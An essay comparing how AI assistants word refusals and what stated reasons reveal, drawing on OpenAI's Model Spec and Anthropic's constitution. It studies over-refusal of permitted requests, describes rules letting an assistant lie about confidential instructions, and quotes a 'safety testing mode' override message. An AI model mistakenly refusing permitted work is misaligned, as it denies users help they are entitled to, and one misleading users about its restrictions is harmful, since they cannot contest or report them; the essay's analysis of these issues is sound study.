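# Category-Level and Element-Level Reasons in AI Refusals

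## How an AI assistant refuses and why its reasons matter

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes refuse a request, meaning that they decline all or part of it. Developers want assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a bomb, but assistants also refuse ordinary requests by mistake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, gives an example. A user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy", the practice of trying to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, is harmful and outdated. The assistant replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that." OpenAI labels this reply a violation because its rules allow criticism of pseudo-scientific practices.

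The user cannot tell from the reply why the assistant refused. The reason might be the mention of gay and trans people, the one-sided argument, or a worry about offending a religious group. The refusal might also come from a filter, or from the business whose website the user is on, rather than from the assistant's own rules. Nor can the user tell whether other wording would work, whether anybody would look at a complaint, or whether the request has counted against their account. Elsewhere, OpenAI's Model Spec gives the same six words as the *correct* reply to a person who wants to multiply a tiny sample of a biological agent, and to a person who asks whether the assistant's hidden instructions contain a certain word.

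A stated reason is the part of a refusal that explains why the assistant declined. A refusal can omit the reason, name a broad policy area, cite a published rule, or identify the part of the request that caused the problem. How much a refusal can truthfully explain depends first on what produced it.

### Three sources of a refusal

Most people picture a refusal as coming from the model itself, the program that writes the answers. Its developer trains it to decline certain requests, and it writes refusals as ordinary text, like everything else it produces. Because it works from the whole conversation, it can give a reason that closely fits the request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an advertisement for a roommate, "someone fun and active", with the line "no white people". The recommended reply contains the advertisement without that line and an explanation that a racial exclusion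 would be discriminatory.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on how the company writes and uses the Model Spec, points out that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, and rarely has information about the safeguards around the assistant itself. A model is therefore poorly placed to explain a block that another part of the system imposed. Even when a model explains its own refusal, the explanation is also generated text, and it may not match whatever in the training produced the refusal.

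A safety classifier is a separate model that scores requests or answers for risk and can block them regardless of what the assistant would have said. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs classifiers with many of its models. According to its technical documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier intervenes, the result is a normal response marked as a refusal, with a label for the policy area and a short explanation. The five labels cover cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and everything else under the usage policy. The sample explanation for cyber harm is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." When a refusal fits no label, both fields stay empty, which Anthropic describes as a normal, permanent value.

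The classifier's explanation therefore gives only a policy area. None of these fields identifies the words that raised the score, and those words may not even be in the user's latest message. A refusal over internal reasoning usually comes from a prompt that asks the model to write out its thinking. Anthropic advises programmers to look for such wording in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives the model) and in the tool descriptions, neither of which users typically see. The cause can also be earlier in the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a companion page, warns that refusals will continue until the software removes or rewords the turn that set off the first one, or clears the history. Until then, a person could ask something harmless and get a refusal because of what they wrote earlier.

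The business running the product largely decides what wording the user sees, and Anthropic advises it to write its own friendly message. In September 2025 it had little choice but to do so, because classifier refusals came with no message, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. A business can now display the supplied explanation, replace it, or have the software send the refused request to a different Claude model. The different model can usually answer, since Anthropic sets each model's safeguards separately, according to what that model can do. The sample explanation about cyber harm is therefore a little misleading if a user reads it alone, because it sounds like a verdict on the request, when a less capable model might have answered it.

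The remaining source is an instruction from an operator, a business that builds a product on a developer's model and may add its own restrictions. (OpenAI's documents call such a business a "developer", a word that elsewhere means the company that makes the model.) In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline that tells its customer service assistant, without giving a reason, not to discuss current weather conditions even if a customer asks. A new employee would probably guess that the company did not want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays, and Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to give the operator the same benefit of the doubt. The model can read the exact rule but can only guess its purpose. The customer may know neither, because users often cannot see an operator's instructions.

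Some operators also want their instructions kept private. OpenAI tells its models to treat the full text of an operator's message as private by default, and to avoid hinting at hidden messages that the user may not know about. In one of its examples, an operator has required answers in metric units only, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. In the recommended reply, the assistant says it can't answer in miles and gives the distance in kilometres, but doesn't mention that a business set this limit or explain why.

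### Full refusals, safe completions and over-refusals

In a full refusal, the assistant declines the whole request, while in a safe completion it refuses only the hazardous part and helps with the rest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the refusal style in the Model Spec to safe completion in September 2025, expecting more helpful and transparent responses. For example, the assistant may give a general overview of methamphetamine, its chemical components, its dangers and its legal status. It must leave out quantities, temperatures and durations, even if the user gives a historical or educational purpose.

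Partial help can mislead in a way that a full refusal doesn't, because the user may take a thinned-out answer for the best the assistant could do. Askell and Carlsmith count it as a fault if Claude helps with a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. OpenAI similarly says of the sun example that giving the distance in kilometres and ignoring the request for miles is a violation, because it misleads the user. A safe completion therefore needs a stated reason at least as much as a full refusal does, and perhaps more.

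Over-refusal is the refusal of requests that the developer's own rules allow, and a single instance is called a mistaken refusal. A refusal that follows those rules is not over-refusal, even if the user is furious about it or has a good argument that the rules are too strict.

The line often runs between two requests on the same subject:

- The roommate advertisement that says "no white people" loses that line. One that says "no parents" should go through whole, and OpenAI marks "Sorry, I can't assist with that" as a violation.
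- A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should get a list. A person who asks how to get away with shoplifting should not.
- The volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre is an acceptable question in geometry. It stops being one when the user wants help to build the bomb and to buy enough explosives.

A reason that named only the subject of the request (discrimination, theft, explosives) would sound equally plausible whether the refusal was correct or mistaken. Neither the user nor a developer's employee skimming the exchange could tell which it was.

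Sometimes the right response depends on where the material came from. OpenAI's models must not look up people's private details, but if a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for the names, class years and phone numbers as a spreadsheet, the assistant should produce it. The user already has the information, so reformatting it adds very little risk, and replying "Sorry, I can't do that" is a violation.

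Classifiers also make this kind of mistake. Anthropic warns that harmless or beneficial work can trigger four of its five labels, all except the one for internal reasoning. Its billing rules roughly indicate where the errors fall. Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only if the label is biological harm, competing AI models or internal reasoning, the areas where it measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. Cyber harm is not one of these areas, so a security engineer probably has more reason than a biologist to suspect that a refusal is mistaken.

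### Specifications and usage policies

A developer's rules appear in specifications and usage policies, which are easy to confuse. A specification, such as the Model Spec or Claude's constitution, is a published document on how the developer's assistant should behave. A usage policy sets out what people may do with the product, and it binds users and operators. Anthropic requires operators to agree to its usage policies, and Askell and Carlsmith write that by accepting them, operators take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. The developer is responsible for fixing a model that departs from the specification, and may act against the account of a person who breaks the usage policy.

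The Model Spec and OpenAI's usage policies can differ on the same piece of text. Under the Model Spec, an assistant may write a persuasive speech for an election candidate as long as the speech does not target a particular person or demographic group, but the usage policies prohibit political campaigning. A campaign worker could therefore get the speech from the assistant and still break the usage policies by using it. OpenAI similarly regards the case of a thief who poses as a shopkeeper as human misuse, not misbehaviour by the AI. Conversely, the person who wanted the distance to the sun in miles ran into a restriction without breaking any policy. This is a reason to be careful with the phrase "against our policies" when writing refusals, because it can read as an accusation when the assistant has only reached a limit.

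Specifications also describe intended behavior. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the present, and does not claim that its models already meet it. The Model Spec covers the model but leaves out much of the surrounding product, including monitoring and policy enforcement, so a user who checks a refusal against it can learn that the request was allowed but not which component refused it. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and instructs each model to follow the version it was trained on, so the current text may differ from the version that the refusing model was trained on.

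### Four tests of a stated reason

The first test of a stated reason is whether it tells the user what the assistant declined and why, clearly enough to act on, for example by rewording the request or looking for help elsewhere. The person who wanted a paragraph on conversion therapy could only guess what the assistant had declined and why.

Contestability is the user's ability to challenge a refusal and have it reviewed, which requires a stated reason that can be disputed and someone to hear the dispute. OpenAI argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and to be able to question it. But the conversation itself is a poor place for an appeal. OpenAI tells its models to generally refuse to argue about how higher-ranking rules apply to their actions, because users trying to talk an assistant out of its rules make the same kinds of arguments as users with a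 real grievance.

Specific reasons help developers correct over-refusal. An engineer can learn little from a report that "it refused my advertisement." If the model had told the user that excluding parents was unlawful discrimination, the engineer could see which rule it had applied too broadly. Operators also need a way to notice refusals. Anthropic cautions that a classifier refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that watches only for errors will miss it.

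Leakage is hazardous information that a refusal's stated reason gives to someone who did not have it. Repeating the user's own words is not leakage in itself, but explaining what makes them dangerous may be. Developers face the same problem with their internal rules, because a detailed policy against revealing hazardous information can contain that information. OpenAI gives this as one reason for keeping some policies confidential.

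More detail will often make a refusal easier to understand, contest and correct, because a reason that identifies the offending phrase gives the user something to change or dispute and lets the developer see where the model went wrong. That detail is harmless when the request involves a roommate advertisement, but when it involves a half-finished recipe for a poison, the same detail could confirm to the user which ingredient matters.

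## Four ways to word the reason

A chemistry teacher asks an assistant for a handout on twelve classroom demonstrations and lists them: red-cabbage indicator, elephant's toothpaste, copper sulfate crystals, flame tests, ink chromatography, dry-ice fog, the iodine clock, a lemon battery, a collapsing can, a hydrogen balloon, the whoosh bottle (alcohol vapour burning in a large bottle) and nitrogen triiodide, a powder that explodes when a feather touches it. Suppose that the developer's rules allow the first eleven and restrict the last, and that the assistant declines the whole handout. The request and the rules are invented. The assistant could word its refusal in four ways:

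- A uniform template is the same refusal sentence for every declined request, with no reason in it: "Sorry, I can't help with that."
- A category-level reason names only a broad policy area: "I can't help with this because it involves explosives."
- A rule citation points to a particular published rule which the user can look up: "I can't help with this because of rule 12 in our published policy, on instructions for making explosives."
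- An element-level reason identifies the part of this request that caused the refusal: "I can't help with this because of the nitrogen triiodide demonstration."

If the refusal uses the template, the teacher might drop the dry ice because it can burn skin, drop the hydrogen balloon, or give up. The word "explosives" narrows the search to the three demonstrations that end in a bang or a whoosh. If the refusal cites a rule number, the teacher can read the rule and see what it covers. If it names the demonstration, the teacher can delete that line and ask again.

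The element-level message above says which part of the request is the problem but not why. A chemistry teacher will know what is wrong with nitrogen triiodide, but a parent helping with a science fair may need a few more words, such as "because it explodes at a touch".

The four designs differ most when the assistant refuses everything. If it instead wrote up eleven demonstrations and left out the triiodide, the teacher could find the missing one however the reason was worded, but only because the teacher had supplied the list to check against.

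### What has to change before the message changes

A tester can tell the designs apart by changing one thing in a request, such that the assistant would still refuse it, and checking whether the refusal message changes.

If the teacher replaces the triiodide with another explosive covered by rule 12, only the element-level message changes. If the replacement is a homemade firework and the policy has a separate rule for fireworks, the rule citation changes too, but the category is still explosives. If the replacement is a restricted demonstration with a poisonous gas, the category-level message changes as well, and only the template stays the same.

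The test compares messages, so a single refusal may not be enough to classify a design. If the assistant attaches "This request goes against our usage policy" to every refusal, the sentence works almost exactly like a template, even though it looks like a reason. The teacher learns only that the obstacle is a policy rather than a lack of ability.

A template refusal doesn't identify even the category of the reason. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into sixteen categories and illustrates them with sample exchanges. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is the reply in four categories. The requests are for the full text of a book (made to a library assistant whose operator forbids it), a way to create a dangerous virus, the lyrics of a song, and a sex scene on a train.

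Von Recum and colleagues also asked four people to label the same 501 refusals. All four agreed on a single category in 27% of cases, and in 10.2% they chose four or more different categories between them. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this partly to replies that gave no clear reason, so the labellers had to guess it from the request. A user who gets a template refusal has to make the same guess. The figures probably overstate how hard it is to label ordinary refusals, because the sample deliberately favoured unusual ones and some of the data was poor.

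### Broad rules and narrow rules

Published rules vary widely in breadth, so the four designs can't be placed on a scale of increasing detail with rule citation between the category and the element.

The first section of prohibitions in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers illegal activity, and its last item covers any other law or regulation that applies where the user is. If a refusal cited that item, the teacher would still have twelve candidates and might also worry about having asked for something illegal. The section on democratic processes prohibits automated calls or messages to voters or officials at scale that conceal their artificial origin. If a campaign worker asked for a dozen pieces of publicity, including a script for such calls, a refusal citing this rule would make clear which piece had broken it. The heading "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons" is about as broad as a category,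 and a refusal that cited only the heading would tell the user little more than the word "weapons".

A rule citation does add a text that the user can read, including its conditions and exceptions. For instance, Anthropic's section on computer systems does not prohibit legal security testing on systems that the user owns or has the owner's authorisation to test. The label "cyber harm" alone would not tell a security engineer this, but after looking up the rule, the engineer might realise that the assistant could not have known about the authorisation, and mention it.

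A rule citation, unlike a template, can also wrongly imply that the user broke a rule. Anthropic warns in the same policy that a block by its real-time safeguards "does not by itself indicate a violation", so a business that cited the policy for every block would sometimes make this mistake.

The definition excludes rules that the user cannot look up. Suppose the library assistant had replied, "The library has asked me not to reproduce whole books." The rule in this reply is a private instruction from an operator, so the reader has no text to consult. By the test, the reply gives an element-level reason, because the reader can tell from it that the obstacle is the whole text and can ask for a summary instead.

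### Counting the information

A hypothetical calculation illustrates the differences. Suppose the teacher knows that exactly one of the twelve demonstrations caused the refusal, and thinks each is equally likely. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so a message that narrows the twelve candidates to *k* carries log₂(12/*k*) bits.

| Design | What must change before the message does | Candidates left | Bits |
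|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform template | Nothing in the request can change it | 12 | 0 |
| Category-level reason | The policy area | 3 | 2 |
| Rule citation | The applicable rule | 1 to 12 | 0 to about 3.6 |
| Element-level reason | The restricted item | 1 | about 3.6 |

The category "explosives" cuts twelve candidates to three, which is two halvings, or two bits. Naming the triiodide cuts twelve to one, which is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. Citing a catch-all rule about illegal activity would give no bits, citing Rule 12, on explosives in general, would give two, and citing a rule about explosives that go off at a touch would give all 3.58.

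The figures depend on the request as much as on the message. If all twelve demonstrations had been explosions, the category-level reason would have given the teacher no information. A vague category, such as the catch-all among Anthropic's classifier labels, would tell the teacher about as little as the template did. Prior knowledge matters too, since a teacher who already thought there was a 50% chance that the triiodide caused the refusal would gain only one bit from seeing it named.

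The same bits are useful to honest and dishonest users. The teacher can use them to find the line to delete. Someone who wants to make the explosive and has added eleven harmless demonstrations as cover can use them to learn that the assistant objects to nitrogen triiodide but not to hydrogen balloons. As long as the assistant can't tell the two people apart, it has to give this information to both or neither. But the count includes only information about where the limit lies, which is far from enough to make nitrogen triiodide.

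A template also hides the location for only one message. The teacher can send six of the demonstrations separately. A refusal means the restricted one is among them, and an answer means it is among the other six. Continuing to halve the list finds the triiodide in at most four further requests, or at most two if the original refusal had mentioned explosives. This assumes that the assistant behaves consistently and that the developer does not step in. A determined person may well do this, but many teachers would stop, or would worry that resending the list in pieces looked like an attempt to get round the rules. So the template probably hinders honest users more than it hinders the people it is meant to frustrate, at least for requests that split up this easily.

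### Hard cases

A refusal can repeat the user's words without identifying the problem. An element-level reason has to depend on the restricted item and not on the harmless ones around it. "I can't help with a handout of twelve classroom demonstrations" isn't an element-level reason, because the wording would change if the teacher had asked for ten demonstrations but not if another restricted demonstration replaced the triiodide. Copying the whole list into the refusal wouldn't help either, because that message would change if the teacher removed any item, even the harmless lemon battery.

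Repetition is harder to judge when the request has only one part. For a request about ways to make counterfeit money, *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts a generic explanation about "this kind of behavior" with a request-specific one that begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal". The specific version names the element, but this doesn't help the user locate the problem because the request has only one element. Only the word "illegal" might give the user new information. Writers of refusals can easily overrate this kind of message, which refers to the specific request but may only repeat what the user typed.

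Some refusals make a moral judgement without giving a rule. "It would be irresponsible to help with this" mentions no policy area, published rule or demonstration. If the assistant says this whenever it refuses, the sentence is a uniform template with a reproach added. If the assistant writes "It would be irresponsible to show students how to make nitrogen triiodide", the reason is element-level, because the judgement is about a particular item. The moral tone does not affect the classification, although it may matter a lot to the reader. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, studied how chatbots regulate moral values when they refuse, and found that refusals that open with an apology tend to then raise the stakes. Von Recum and colleagues found so many appeals to ethics, mostly alongside other reasons, that they left "ethical considerations" out of their categories.

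A message may also name both the category and the element: "I can't help with explosives, and that includes the nitrogen triiodide demonstration." This message is element-level because swapping the restricted item changes it. It carries 3.6 bits about location rather than 5.6, because anyone who knows which item caused the refusal learns nothing more from being told which group of three contains it.

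Mentioning the category is still worthwhile because the teacher then knows to avoid other explosives too. A teacher who knows only that the triiodide was the problem might replace it with another explosive and get a second refusal. The bit count doesn't include this benefit because it measures only what the teacher learns about the twelve demonstrations already on the list.

### Earlier ways of sorting refusals

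Most existing taxonomies do not sort refusals by how much the user learns. Von Recum and colleagues sort them by the ground for refusing. Their main division separates things a model should not do, such as breaking the law, invading someone's privacy or disobeying the operator, from things it cannot do, such as drawing a picture when it can only produce text. The categories branch into 992 more detailed scenarios. All four designs could appear in any of the "should not" categories, since the assistant can disclose more or less of the same ground. Even the most detailed scenario describes a kind of request, so it may fit two of the teacher's demonstrations, in which case it does not serve as an element-level reason.

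Their categories also overlap, so a category-level reason can be true but incomplete. A request to a text-only model for an explicit picture, for example, falls under both sexual content and the inability to make images. If the refusal mentions only the sexual content, the user may ask for a tamer picture and only then learn that the model can't make images.

Replies can also be sorted by what the model does. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang and colleagues, 2023), a set of 939 instructions that a responsible model should not follow, sorts replies into six actions. The model can decline to assist, refute the opinion in the question, discuss both sides, answer cautiously with a disclaimer, admit that it lacks the ability or certainty to answer, or do as the user asked. All four refusals of the teacher's handout would count as declining to assist. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and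 colleagues, 2024) distinguishes denials based on technical inability from those based on policy. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates refusals that give no reason from those that appeal to capacity, policy or ethics.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the closest matching scheme, partly adapted from Wester and colleagues. It runs from direct refusal through explanation-based refusal, redirection and partial compliance to full compliance. Direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that", corresponds to the uniform template. Partial compliance means giving general information without saying that the specifics have been left out, so there is no stated reason to classify.

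An explanation-based refusal declines and gives the reasoning. Zheng and colleagues' example leaves a blank for the reasons, which the teacher's assistant could fill with "it involves explosives", rule 12, or the nitrogen triiodide. A study that treats all three as explanations can show whether people prefer some reason to none, but not which reason they prefer.

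## What developers' published specifications ask for

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells its assistant which of the four designs to use. Both want the assistant to be open about not helping, though OpenAI allows some exceptions, and both are less strict about whether it explains why. They disagree over how much an operator can stop the assistant from saying and whether it may lie to protect a secret.

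### OpenAI's refusal guideline

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) covers the wording of refusals in a short section, "When appropriate, be helpful when refusing". If a full answer would include something restricted, the assistant should typically explain briefly why it can't give one, then help as much as the rules permit. If the user has made an illicit purpose explicit, it should simply refuse, for example with "Sorry, I can't help with [X]". In either case, it shouldn't preach, comment on itself or mention that OpenAI trained it.

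OpenAI doesn't specify how precise the X should be. Filling it with "that" produces the same sentence for every refusal, while "explosives" gives a category-level reason and "the nitrogen triiodide demonstration" gives an element-level one. The instruction to explain briefly doesn't settle the choice either, because a category-level reason such as "it involves explosives" would satisfy it.

The refusal guideline is fairly new and may not last. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first version in May 2024, lists ten default behaviours, none of which is about how to word a refusal. On 29 October 2026 the company introduced a new version, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The refusal guideline was among the style rules in 2025, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*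 (2026), the revision retires much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in his newsletter post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The general approach has therefore probably survived, but anyone who writes refusals to OpenAI's standard should check the current text before relying on the 2025 wording.

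OpenAI ranks its rules at five levels of authority, and the refusal guideline is at the lowest. Operators and users can override a rule at this level implicitly, through the context they set up. The rule that an assistant should be explicit when it can't follow an instruction is at the highest level, which nobody can override. So the assistant generally has to say when it isn't doing something, but explaining why is only a default. This flexibility suits operators whose game or voice products need very short replies, and equally those who would rather not have customers asking about their restrictions.

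### What the examples add

Some of OpenAI's recommended replies are more specific than the guideline requires. In one example, a user who wants to propose a partnership asks for the email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details of everyone who works at a company called Acme. The assistant declines to share the last four and suggests another way to approach the company. It doesn't mention email addresses, so the user can infer that those might be acceptable. Another user wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The assistant offers a persuasive letter that isn't personally targeted. It objects to targeting a specific person and to exploiting his insecurities, so the user knows which two features to drop.

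OpenAI also gives an example of a mistaken refusal with a plausible category-level reason. A user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the assistant refuses on the grounds that "it's important to protect the privacy of private individuals". OpenAI marks this refusal as a violation. Estate agents advertise their contact details, so the privacy rule doesn't apply.

In at least one case, OpenAI requires the assistant to offer other help when it refuses, but not to give a reason. A user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. Replying only "Sorry, I can't help with that" is a violation. The reply becomes acceptable when the assistant adds that it can explain how to appeal an insurer's decision or find a patient advocate, even though it still hasn't said why it declined. Most people can guess what is wrong with forging a signature, but the omission would matter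 more in a request with several parts.

Two replies to a user who wants racist jokes illustrate the ban on preaching. In the acceptable one, the assistant declines and adds, "I don't write content that insults people based on race or ethnicity." In the unacceptable one, it says it can't "in good conscience condone racism" and tells the user to treat everyone with kindness. Both replies identify the problem equally well, but the second also implies that the user needs to be taught how to treat people, which is irritating when the refusal is correct and more so when it is a mistake.

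OpenAI's neutral tone may lead users to mistake a rule for a lack of ability, because nearly all of the recommended replies use "can't" even though the model could write the jokes. Wester and colleagues distinguished technical denials from policy denials to capture this confusion.

The user can also ask for the reason. In one example, a person who enjoys reading erotica with their wife asks why the assistant won't help write it. The recommended reply attributes the refusal to OpenAI policies, which prohibit sexually explicit content, and cites the May 2024 Model Spec, where OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether to allow such content in suitable contexts. This rule citation comes only in the second reply. OpenAI marks it as a violation to refuse again without engaging, to argue that the restriction is justified, or to give in. The assistant may report a rule but shouldn't defend it. Waiting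 until the user asks keeps the first refusal short for the many people who don't care about the policy, but people who don't think to ask, or who assume that asking is pointless, won't hear about the rule.

### Three answers about weapons

The recommended replies to three requests about weapons differ in ways that the guideline only partly explains:

- A person asks how to multiply a tiny sample of a biological agent. The assistant replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that."
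- A person asks for the steps in building a remotely detonated bomb. The assistant declines to provide "instructions on making weapons or explosives" because they could cause real-world harm, and offers to discuss general engineering processes in safe fields.
- A person wants help to build a spherical bomb and asks for its volume, so as to buy enough explosives. The assistant replies, "Sorry, I can't help with calculating quantities for explosives."

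The first reply is a template, the second gives a category, and the third names a task. Commenting on the first, OpenAI says that a hard refusal is appropriate for malicious intent. This explains why the reply offers no further help, but not why it calls the request only "that", since the person buying explosives also declares a purpose and gets a more specific reply.

OpenAI doesn't state a rule that reasons should become vaguer as the danger grows, but severity would be a natural explanation. Biological weapons could kill far more people than a single bomb, and OpenAI blacked out the name of the agent even in its own published example. By contrast, the volume of a sphere is a school formula, and telling someone that the assistant won't calculate it reveals nothing dangerous.

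The differences may be partly accidental. The same request for a sexual story about a high-school student and a teacher appears twice in OpenAI's specification. The first recommended reply is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." In the second, the assistant names sexual content involving minors as the problem and offers a related story without sexual detail. The only difference between the cases is that the first includes a message telling the assistant to ignore its safety policies because it is in a "safety testing mode". OpenAI doesn't explain why this message should remove the reason from the reply, and may have written the examples at different times.

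The reply about explosive quantities is also less accurate than it looks. OpenAI allows the same calculation when the user mentions no plan to build the bomb, so the user's stated purpose caused the refusal, not the calculation. A true element-level reason would have been "because you want to build it".

One argument for leaving that out is that a person who learned that the purpose was the obstacle could delete it, ask again and get the number. The secrecy protects very little here, since a calculator would do as well, but the same trick might work for information that is harder to find. Leaving the reason out hurts honest users whom the assistant has misunderstood. A novelist who writes the request in a character's voice, for example, learns that the assistant won't do the sum, but may never realise that it took the purpose literally.

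The assistant also cannot clear up the misunderstanding by asking. OpenAI marks "do you intend to actually build the bomb?" as a violation, because an assistant should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The rule spares innocent people an insulting question, and a dangerous person could lie in response anyway. But because explicit illicit intent gets the simple refusal, a user whose intent the assistant has misread receives the least explanation and no invitation to correct the mistake.

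### Secrets that a refusal can reveal

An honest explanation may also conflict with another OpenAI rule, "Do not reveal privileged information", which includes OpenAI's non-public policies, messages from operators and the model's hidden reasoning. The assistant may not repeat this information without permission, or paraphrase it in a way that lets someone reconstruct it. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer service agent who has studied a training manual and can use it to answer questions, but shouldn't show it to customers or mention that it exists.

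This rule has the highest level of authority, so it overrides the guideline on explaining refusals. If the real reason is in an unpublished policy, the assistant can at most describe the conflict in broad terms, as with the distance to the sun in kilometres.

Operators can make this easier by deciding in advance what the assistant may share. In one example, a shop instructs its assistant not to give refunds, which only a store associate can approve, and to use empathetic language with customers who complain. The shop lets the assistant share the first instruction but not the second, so a customer who asks about refunds learns what the assistant can't do and whom to see instead. If an operator writes a shareable reason next to each restriction, the model doesn't have to infer how much it may disclose.

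A refusal can itself reveal a secret. Suppose that strictly confidential instructions forbid the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions include it. The assistant can safely refuse, because it would refuse the same question about any other word. The user then asks whether it recognises the text "Never use the word". Refusing would now confirm the guess, because the assistant would have no reason to refuse if the guess were wrong. OpenAI wants an evasive answer here and, if the user insists on yes or no, a false "NO".

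OpenAI ranks the ways an assistant can respond when asked about confidential instructions. From best to worst, they are a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing confidential information. OpenAI permits lies only about instructions explicitly marked as confidential. If an instruction bans the word "delve" but isn't marked confidential, the assistant should admit that it can't use the word, and OpenAI counts refusing to discuss the ban as over-refusal.

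OpenAI applies the same reasoning to hazardous information. In its example, a user describes combining three chemicals in a certain order and asks whether the assistant knows of any applications, hoping to confirm that they make a chemical weapon. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is a violation because it would confirm this. In the recommended reply, the assistant says it isn't aware of any applications and offers to guess what happens at each step. A uniform template can thus leak information when the assistant uses it only for correct guesses, even though it seems the most discreet of the four designs.

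The argument for lying is that it may keep someone from confirming a recipe for a weapon, and OpenAI expects such prompts to be extremely rare in normal use. But an honest chemist who asked the question would get a false answer with no sign of a restriction, and so would not know there was anything to contest or report. People who know about the policy also have some reason to doubt the assistant when it truthfully says that it knows of no application. The assistant could instead refuse every question of this form, including the wrong guesses, as it does with the first question about "delve". That would be honest and would reveal nothing, but it would mean refusing many ordinary chemistry questions.

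### Content left out for legal reasons

OpenAI's most demanding rule on explanations applies when local law requires the assistant to leave out something the Model Spec would allow. In every affected response, the assistant must tell the user what type of information it left out and why, without disclosing the content. It must also identify anything it added for legal reasons.

Suppose a country bans the publication of opinion polls in the last week before an election, and a user there asks for a summary of the campaign. The assistant might write, "I've left out recent poll results because the law here bans publishing them this week." The user learns what is missing without learning the numbers, and can judge how much the omission matters. Writing only "some content is unavailable" would fail because it gives neither the type of content nor the reason for leaving it out.

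This message is somewhere between a category and an element under the test of swapping one restricted item for another. It would stay the same if a different poll were missing, but "recent poll results" is much narrower than "politics". The message is a rule citation only if the assistant names the law, which OpenAI doesn't require. Naming it would help a user check whether the law really restricts those results.

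This rule is stricter than the refusal guideline because the assistant "must" give the notice, rather than "typically" giving it, and neither operators nor users can switch the requirement off. A user may therefore get a fuller explanation for a restriction that a legislature imposed than for one that OpenAI chose. One reason is that OpenAI regards the Model Spec as the main explanation of its own rules, and readers couldn't learn about local changes from it. The notice also has a political reason, since many people would never find out that certain facts existed if an assistant with hundreds of millions of users silently omitted them at a government's request.

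The rule has a weakness, because a government that bans certain information may also ban any mention of the ban. OpenAI says it will operate within applicable law and that the notice is mandatory, but in such a country it might be unable to both obey the law and give the notice. It allows the assistant to refuse requests when necessary to uphold its principles, but a refusal would raise the same question of what the assistant could say about the reason.

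### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. In the January 2026 constitution, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be open about declining all or part of a task, but they allow it to withhold its reasons when that is prudent.

When a request has several parts, this openness can be almost enough to produce an element-level reason, because Claude would have to tell the chemistry teacher which demonstration it had left out. OpenAI's guideline slightly favors category-level reasons, because "I can't give the full list, since some of it involves explosives" would count as a brief explanation of why, even though the teacher would have to work out which demonstration was missing. If Claude declines the whole handout, however, it can be fully open about the refusal by saying "I won't help with this" without telling the teacher the cause.

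The freedom to withhold reasons has an obvious use with hazardous requests. Nobody can list in advance every case in which an explanation would help someone to improve a weapon, and a model that had to explain itself every time would sometimes give away too much. But "prudent" is a loose standard. If Claude refuses a harmless request without giving a reason, an outside reviewer can criticise the refusal but can hardly show that the silence broke the constitution. Under OpenAI's guideline, the same silence would at least be a departure from the default. (Whether either company's models follow these texts in practice is a separate matter.)

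Anthropic is firmer with operators than OpenAI is. Regardless of an operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. The airline's customer who asks about the weather should therefore hear that Claude can't discuss it. Claude needn't reveal that the airline gave the instruction or guess at its purpose. The customer can then check a forecast instead of rephrasing the question.

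Under OpenAI's rules, by contrast, an operator can mark an instruction as confidential and have the assistant apply it without acknowledging the conflict. OpenAI's examples also include gentler ways of hiding a restriction. When someone asks a recipe app for sports news, the recommended reply is that the assistant's "area of expertise is culinary recipes and advice". The user can tell that the app won't help with sports news, but the wording presents the operator's choice as a limit on the model's knowledge, even though the model may know plenty about sport.

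Anthropic's minimum can make it hard for an operator to keep a legitimate secret. If a company is negotiating a merger and instructs its assistant not to discuss it, the reply "I can't discuss a merger" could suggest to a journalist that one is under way. The company could avoid this by instructing the assistant to decline all questions about its corporate plans, so that the refusal would be the same whether or not there was a merger. Customers would then get a less precise answer to ordinary questions, such as whether new branches are planned.

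The two companies differ most on lying. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude basically never to lie or actively deceive anyone, even with white lies that most people consider harmless. Claude may decline to share something, but it shouldn't pretend not to know it. If it recognised the three chemicals in OpenAI's example, it couldn't claim to be unaware of any application. It could refuse and risk confirming the user's guess, or it could routinely decline such questions whatever the answer. Under Anthropic's rule, an honest chemist can see the refusal and object to it, but a dishonest one also gets a little more information.

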